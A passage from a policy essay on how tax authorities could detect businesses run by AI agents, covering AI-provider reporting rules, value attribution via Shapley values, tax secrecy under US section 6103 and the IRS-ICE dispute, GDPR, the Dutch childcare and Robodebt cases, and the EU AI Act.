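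Neither kind of report covers a firm that downloads a model and runs it on its own computers. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips and monitoring built into the hardware. The register might identify a company that bought thousands of chips, but it would be a heavy burden to impose to find one translation agency. It would also show who owned the chips without showing whether they were used to translate contracts or render films. A question on the company tax return would be much cheaper, though the authority would have to rely on the company to answer honestly.

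### Why recording an owner is easier than dividing the value

Syed and colleagues proposed a more ambitious system in September 2026. Each AI agent or robot above a certain size would have an "activity passport", a digital record with eight fields: an identifier, its legal owner, the country where it operates, its type of task, its energy and computing use, its output, a safety rating and the origin of its model. The agent would have no legal rights.

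A "factor-origin ledger" would then divide the value of each piece of work among people, AI agents, robots, data and ordinary capital. In the paper's example, a delivery company adds $1 million of value in a month with 30 couriers, 40 dispatch agents and 50 delivery robots. The ledger credits 25% of that value to the agents and 30% to the robots, a total of $550,000. After the company deducts $50,000 of running costs, a 12.6% levy on the remaining $500,000 comes to $63,000.

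Syed and colleagues give these percentages without calculating them from data. They suggest several methods for calculating them, including the Shapley value from game theory, which is the average of what a contributor adds on joining the work, taken over every order in which the contributors could have joined.

A translation shows why the result is hard to verify. Suppose an agent and a human reviewer together produce a translation that adds 100 euros of value. The reviewer could have added 30 euros alone in the same time. The agent could have added 60 euros alone if the customer accepted unchecked work, but nothing if they insisted on a human check.

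| Euros | Customer accepts unchecked work | Customer insists on a human check |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 60 | 0 |
| Reviewer alone | 30 | 30 |
| Both together | 100 | 100 |
| Agent's Shapley value | 65 | 35 |
| Reviewer's Shapley value | 35 | 65 |

In the middle column, the reviewer adds 30 euros if she comes first and 40 if she comes after the agent, an average of 35. When the customer insists on a human check, the two shares are reversed, although the work and the price are the same. Another proposed method removes one contributor and measures the loss. If the customer accepts unchecked work, this method would credit the agent with 70 euros and the reviewer with 40, which adds up to more than the translation was worth.

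An official can check who owns an agent by comparing its passport with a company register or by seeing whose bank account receives the money. The value an agent adds is harder to check because it depends on what would have happened without the agent, which no invoice or log records. The company would know most about this, but it would also gain by understating the agent's contribution. In the delivery example, each percentage point that the company moved from agents to people would save it $1,260 a month.

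Syed and colleagues recognize much of this. They expect attribution to be imprecise where people and AI work closely together, and they warn that companies may relabel work, split it into small tasks or send false data. They propose automated audits of the passport data, but much of that data would come from the same companies. The owner and country fields would be useful for a warning system even without the ledger. The number of passports would be less useful, since an owner can run the same work through two agents or 200.

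### Matching a provider's report with the agency's returns

Suppose an AI provider reports that it billed the translation agency 200,000 euros for the year, excluding VAT. The agency's VAT returns show 300,000 euros of purchases, which leaves a plausible 100,000 for its other suppliers. Its company tax return lists 200,000 euros of AI spending, which matches the provider's report. The analyst then compares the bill with the agency's 1 million euros of sales and its payroll, which lists no employees, and adds the agency to the list of firms to question.

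Often the figures will disagree, and many of the explanations are innocent.

| Provider reports | Agency declares as AI spending | Possible explanations | What the analyst would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 120,000 | The agency put some of the cost under software, bought credits for next year, or hid part of its business | Its other cost lines, then customers' records of its sales |
| 240,000 | 200,000 | The provider included 20% VAT by mistake | The VAT on the invoices |
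| 200,000 | No return | The agency has closed, files under another company's number, or is hiding its business | The registration and the account that paid the bill |
| Nothing | 200,000 | The agency bought through a reseller, runs its own model, or invented the cost | The supplier's invoices |

An invented cost most resembles Ecuador's case, where suppliers' reports covered only some of a company's purchases, so the tax authority could tell when declared costs were too low but not when they were too high. If every large AI provider had to report, an unexplained deduction for AI services would be more suspicious, but the agency could still enter a false cost on a line of its tax return that nobody else reports.

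### An illustrative minimal rule

The following draft is an illustration, not a law or a published proposal. It combines provider reports with the AI spending line and leaves out the invoice field, layoff disclosure and any attempt to divide value between people and AI.

| Part of the rule | Illustrative draft |
|---|---|
| Who reports | Any company that sells businesses access to AI models or agents, including cloud companies, resellers and affiliates that pass on the cost |
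| Threshold | Customers billed at least 10,000 euros over the past four quarters, excluding VAT |
| Content | Both companies' tax numbers and the amount billed for AI that quarter; if the provider can't separate AI from other products, the whole bill and a note |
| Frequency | Every quarter, within a month of its end |
| What the customer files | Total AI spending on its yearly tax return if it reaches 10,000 euros, including the cost of running models on its own computers |
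| Exemptions | Sales to consumers, and sales for which the authority already receives an electronic invoice that identifies the AI service and its price |

The threshold would leave out a translator who pays 100 euros a month for AI tools. The agency would have to split its 200,000 euros among at least 21 providers to avoid being reported. There is no minimum number of employees, so a firm could not avoid the rules by replacing its staff with AI. Providers would not hand over customers' instructions, documents or logs.

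Quarterly reports would cost more than yearly ones, but most providers already bill monthly. Unlike yearly reports, quarterly ones would arrive soon enough to support a first alert. The customer's own yearly figure would come later and serve only as a check.

The rule would be hardest to enforce against foreign providers, because a country may have no practical way to fine them. It could instead stop businesses from deducting what they pay AI providers that don't report. At a 25% tax rate, the agency would then owe an extra 50,000 euros in tax on its 200,000 euros of AI services, giving it a strong reason to choose a provider that complied. This would be harsh on customers with no good alternative, so a government might reserve it for large bills.

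The draft would also miss an agency that bought finished translations from an AI-run company abroad, because the company would be selling translations rather than access to AI. The agency's return would show a foreign supplier and no AI spending. To find out how the supplier produced the translations, an official would have to ask the agency for its contract and correspondence, or ask the supplier's government for help.

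## Acting on an alert within the limits of tax secrecy

An official who has established that AI agents run a translation agency can usually tell almost no one outside the tax authority. Most countries keep tax records secret because the law compels people to hand over facts they would rather keep private, such as a firm's profit margin. Secrecy also limits what politicians can do with the records. In the United States, Congress tightened the rules after the Watergate scandal exposed abuses of taxpayers' information (Raymond, 2026, *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*).

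### What American law protects

Section 6103, the Internal Revenue Code's *Confidentiality and disclosure of returns and return information*, forbids officials to disclose tax information unless the code specifically allows it. Besides the return itself, the section protects a taxpayer's identity, income and payments, whether the IRS is examining them, and other data the IRS prepares about what they may owe. A score that ranked the agency as probably AI-run would very likely be protected too. The rule exempts only data that cannot identify a taxpayer "directly or indirectly".

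The IRS could probably build an alert for its own use, since the tax code defines tax administration to include developing tax policy and gathering statistics. Sending the results to another agency is much harder, as a dispute over immigration enforcement shows.

In 2025 the IRS agreed to share information with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) for criminal investigations. ICE asked for the addresses of about 1.28 million people and received 47,289, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026). The tax code allows such requests only if they include the taxpayer's name and address. In 42,695 cases, however, the IRS matched the name and taxpayer number but checked only that the address ICE supplied included a five- or nine-digit number. A judge remarked that ICE could have entered "Don't Care 12345",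 according to Thomson Reuters' *Members of Congress Tell Court IRS Unlawfully Gave ICE Bulk Addresses*. The code also lets only officials "personally and directly engaged" in the investigation receive the information, but a single ICE employee received all 47,289 addresses.

Fortune's *The IRS turned over confidential taxpayer info to ICE approximately 42,695 times* (2026) reports that the judge counted all 42,695 disclosures as violations. The IRS estimated that ICE had supplied a faulty address for less than 5% of the people whose addresses the IRS gave it. The numbers differ because the judge objected to the missing check, even when the address ICE supplied was good.

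In February 2026 a federal appeals court declined to block the agreement, because the tax code lets the IRS disclose addresses in answer to a proper request. In September the same court upheld an order against the bulk procedure the IRS used to carry it out. FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* (2026) reports that the court warned officials of "steep civil and criminal consequences" for willful disclosure. In October, judges on a second appeals court hearing a related case suggested that the government's reading of the law could expose nearly anyone's returns, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*.

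A bulk list of suspected AI-run firms would have the same defect, because nobody would have checked whether there was a legal ground for sharing each name. The list would also wrongly include many firms, since most flags in the earlier example were false alarms even after two checks.

### European law and exchanged reports

EU countries have their own tax secrecy laws, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) adds rules about personal data. The GDPR protects people but not companies, so it covers the translation agency's sales if the owner is a sole proprietor. If the agency is a company, its sales generally are not personal data, and national tax secrecy law has to protect them.

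Under the GDPR, an authority that collects personal data for one purpose may not use it for an incompatible one. Statistical use counts as compatible if the authority applies safeguards, and a parliament can authorize incompatible uses that are necessary and proportionate. The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone. American law mostly lists who may receive tax data, whereas European courts also ask whether a use goes too far. In 2020 a Dutch court stopped SyRI, a system that combined government records to score people's risk of fraud, because it was too opaque. Slovakia's Constitutional Court considered eKasa, which sends data from shops' cash registers to the tax authority. *Error 404* (Hadwick, 2023) reports that the court required a specific legal framework and safeguards because machine learning had made such surveillance much more powerful.

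Country-by-country reports from abroad carry a further restriction. Countries exchange many of them under a multilateral tax convention that reserves the information for tax purposes. If the British authority wanted to show an AI safety body a Japanese group's report it had received from Japan, Japanese law would have to allow that use and the Japanese authority would have to agree to it. A country that ignored these conditions could lose access to future reports.

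### Five steps after an alert

No authority has published rules for acting on an alert about AI-run business, so the standards of evidence in this table are suggestions. The steps are ordered from least to most intrusive.

| Step | Evidence needed | Who may receive the information |
|---|---|---|
| Publish industry totals | An estimate with a known margin of error | Anyone, if the totals can't identify a firm |
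| Pass data to the statistics office | A statistical purpose, but no suspicion of any firm | Statisticians, who may publish only totals |
| Write to the firm | At least two unusual signals, such as falling wages and a large AI bill | The owner or her representative |
| Visit the firm | No reply, or a reply that the records contradict, and some tax at stake | The owner, and officials working on the case |
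| Refer it to another authority | Specific facts that point to a crime or danger named in law | Only the officials the law names |

Published totals can reveal a single firm's sales. If a region has two AI-run agencies, with sales of 1,000,000 and 600,000 euros, and the authority publishes a total of 1,600,000, each owner can subtract her own sales to learn her rival's. Statistics offices usually withhold a figure that is based on very few firms or dominated by one. Changes in the totals can also reveal a firm's sales. If the published count rises from ten firms to eleven and their sales rise by a million euros, anyone who knows which agency has just dismissed its staff can guess its sales. Publishing a rounded share for the whole country avoids most of this risk.

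Removing names before passing data to the statistics office may not be enough either. If a town has only one translation agency with a million euros in sales, those details identify it. American law addresses this by limiting who may receive identifiable data. Census Bureau staff may receive identifiable returns for statistical work, and Bureau of Economic Analysis staff may receive information from corporate returns, but both may release only anonymous results. The Census Bureau could therefore compare firms' tax records with their answers to its surveys about AI. It could not tell the IRS which firms reported using agents, because census law protects those answers.

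A letter is the first step that affects a particular firm. The tax authority can normally demand answers only on matters that bear on tax. An owner who has declared everything correctly owes the same amount whether agents or people set her prices, so she might be entitled not to say which do. The letter could ask her to answer voluntarily and to let the authority share her reply. Section 6103 allows a taxpayer to name someone who may receive her information, and that person may use it only for the purpose she agreed to. Companies that publicize their experiments, like Andon Labs, might well consent, but an owner with something to hide would not, so the shared cases would be unrepresentative.

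The authority should normally write to the owner before it asks her AI supplier or customers about her, because asking them reveals that officials are looking at her business. When American officials question such third parties, they may reveal taxpayer information only as far as necessary to get facts they cannot reasonably obtain otherwise.

Visits cost more and are more intrusive, particularly when the firm's address is the owner's apartment, where inspectors may need her consent or a warrant. An unusual ratio of wages to sales is not enough to justify a visit. Inspectors would have a stronger reason if the owner claimed that ten people work for her but the payroll filing listed none, because undeclared wages would affect the tax she owes.

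### Whether an AI safety body could be told

Section 6103 has no exception for AI safety. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models, is part of the Commerce Department, but the statistical exception covers only two agencies in that department, the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The center therefore could not receive tax data that identified a firm unless the firm consented.

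Other exceptions let the IRS warn certain agencies on its own initiative.

| What the IRS has found | Whom it may tell | Would an AI alert qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Possible evidence of a federal crime, in information that did not come from the taxpayer | The head of the agency that enforces that law | No, since using agents to run a business is not in itself a crime |
| Imminent danger of death or injury | Federal or state law enforcement | Only in an extreme case, such as an AI-run chemical supplier whose records pointed to a planned attack |
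| Information that may relate to terrorism, again not from the taxpayer | The agency that investigates it | Only if the records pointed to terrorism |

Under the condition about where the information came from, fraud investigators could receive a payment company's report of the agency's receipts but would generally need a court order to see the agency's own tax return. None of these exceptions covers the concern that people are gradually losing influence over the economy, because that is neither a crime nor an imminent danger to anyone in particular.

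A financial-intelligence unit, which collects reports of suspected money laundering, is more likely to be told. The American unit, FinCEN, is part of the Treasury but cannot freely use tax returns. The IRS could probably pass it evidence of laundering that came from third parties. European countries generally let tax officials report suspected laundering to their own units. A translation agency with no staff and a million euros in sales might look like a front for money laundering. But once an official had confirmed that AI agents did the translations and real customers paid for them, the suspicion would be gone, along with the usual reason for a report. The unit would therefore tend to hear about firms that officials could not explain, and not about those confirmed to be run by AI.

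### Two cases in which automated flags harmed people

The Dutch tax authority, which also paid childcare benefits, used a model to flag parents who might be claiming them fraudulently. The model gave foreigners a higher risk score. According to Hadwick, the authority made parents repay 35,000 euros on average and up to 250,000, and later inquiries found that 94% of the model's predictions were wrong. The authority also shared the fraud label with other public and private bodies. Parents lost access to loans and bank accounts, and child protection services took some of their children away. The cabinet resigned over the affair in 2021. Hadwick cites estimates of 40,000 victims and 5.5 billion euros in compensation.

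Accounts differ on how much the model did by itself. Hadwick describes a system that could stop payments without any human input. Amnesty International, which also investigated the affair, says that officials reviewed the cases the model selected without learning why it had selected them. If Amnesty is right, human review before a penalty is an adequate safeguard only if the official can see the reasons for the flag and has the time and authority to reject it.

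An alert for AI-run business could repeat the discrimination even without using nationality. Immigrants who work alone and buy services from their home countries would have large foreign purchases and no payroll, like the translation agency. Before using the alert, the authority should compare its false-alarm rates for different groups of owners. It should also delete flags that officials have found to be wrong and keep all flags from banks, which tax secrecy already does well.

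Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019, involved a simpler mistake. Welfare officials compared the income that benefit recipients had reported every two weeks with yearly figures from the tax office. When the two differed and the recipient could not explain why, the system often spread the yearly income evenly over the period. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits. Averaging would give her A$1,000 for every two weeks of the year, so she would seem to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits. In 2021 the Federal Court of Australia found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this.

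An analyst could make the same error with the translation agency. If the agency dismissed its ten employees at the end of June, after paying them 300,000 euros that year, averaging would assign 150,000 euros of those wages to the second half of the year. The payroll filings show nothing for those months, so the agency would appear to have paid that amount to undeclared workers. Officials should compare only records that cover the same period. They should also have to prove their case, since Robodebt in effect left people to disprove debts with payslips that were sometimes years old.

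### Whether the EU's AI Act covers tax enforcement

The EU's AI Act imposes its main duties, including human oversight, record-keeping and data-quality checks, on "high-risk" systems. Its list of high-risk uses includes law enforcement but has no entry for tax. According to an explanatory passage in the Act, systems do not count as high-risk law enforcement if they are specifically intended for tax authorities' administrative proceedings or the administrative work of financial-intelligence units.

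Hadwick, writing about a draft with a similar passage, argues that administrative and criminal enforcement cannot be separated like this. The same false return may be a mistake or a crime, depending on what the taxpayer intended. A risk model predicts only that a return is wrong, and officials determine intent later, when a mistaken flag may already have caused harm. Countries also define tax crimes differently, so the same software could be high-risk in one country and exempt in another. Rizzo and Hassan (2024) likewise warn that the lower classification could expose taxpayers to significant harm.

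The case for the exemption is that criminal penalties are generally harsher than administrative ones, and that much of the AI in tax offices is harmless. Hadwick agrees that chatbots that answer taxpayers' questions are harmless. But the Dutch affair weakens the argument about penalties, since an administrative process took people's savings and led to some losing their children. Hadwick's argument is therefore persuasive for software that selects people for investigation.

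Software that only estimates AI-run firms' share of an industry, such as 10% of translation sales, should not be high-risk, though software that ranks owners to investigate might be. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give a parallel from education, where a system that analyzes trends in students' attainment is not high-risk because nobody uses its output to make decisions about individual students.

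The dispute over classification may matter less than it seems. The Act's law-enforcement entries mostly concern people rather than companies, and the Act does not cover software that only follows rules written by people. It would probably not have covered Robodebt's averaging, and it might not cover a ranking that averages a firm's percentiles. An amendment that took effect in July also postponed the duties, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary from the Slovenian regulator, gives the new date for the listed uses as December 2, 2027. Until then, an authority would adopt such safeguards only by choice or because data-protection law required them.

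### Whether people would report less

People may declare less if they think their tax records will be used against them in other ways. In the ICE case, 115 members of Congress argued that lawmakers wrote section 6103 partly to promote voluntary compliance. Nina Olson, whose organization brought the case, said trust in the tax system depends on protecting taxpayers' information. These arguments come from interested parties, and little measurement supports them. The Budget Lab at Yale projected in 2025 that sharing data with ICE could cost about $300 billion in tax revenue over ten years, but it had to assume how many immigrants would stop paying.

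In the experiments in Chile and Norway, firms declared more when they expected the tax authority to look closely. But those firms were worried about their tax bills, and the objection concerns people who fear something else, such as immigrants who may fear deportation. The owner of an AI-run business currently has little to fear from being identified, though that would change if governments began to restrict such businesses or tax them more heavily.

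Even a moderate response would harm the warning system as well as the budget, because hidden sales delay an alert, as in the earlier example of sole proprietors. If the owners of AI-run agencies responded to the system by hiding a fifth of their sales, and the true AI-run share doubled every year, an alert set at 10% would come more than three months late.

If officials published only totals, owners would have much less reason to hide that AI agents run their businesses. A finance ministry that wants to know whether wage taxes will keep falling, or a government deciding whether to retrain translators, needs the AI-run share of each industry but not the names of businesses. Officials would still have to question some owners to measure the alert's error rates, but lawmakers could bar anyone from using the answers in an audit or passing them on, as they do with census replies.

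Totals would not identify a particular dangerous business or an agent without an owner. An AI safety body that needed names could seek its own legal power to ask AI suppliers and payment companies about their customers. Those companies' records are not tax returns, so the body could request them without opening every other firm's tax files.
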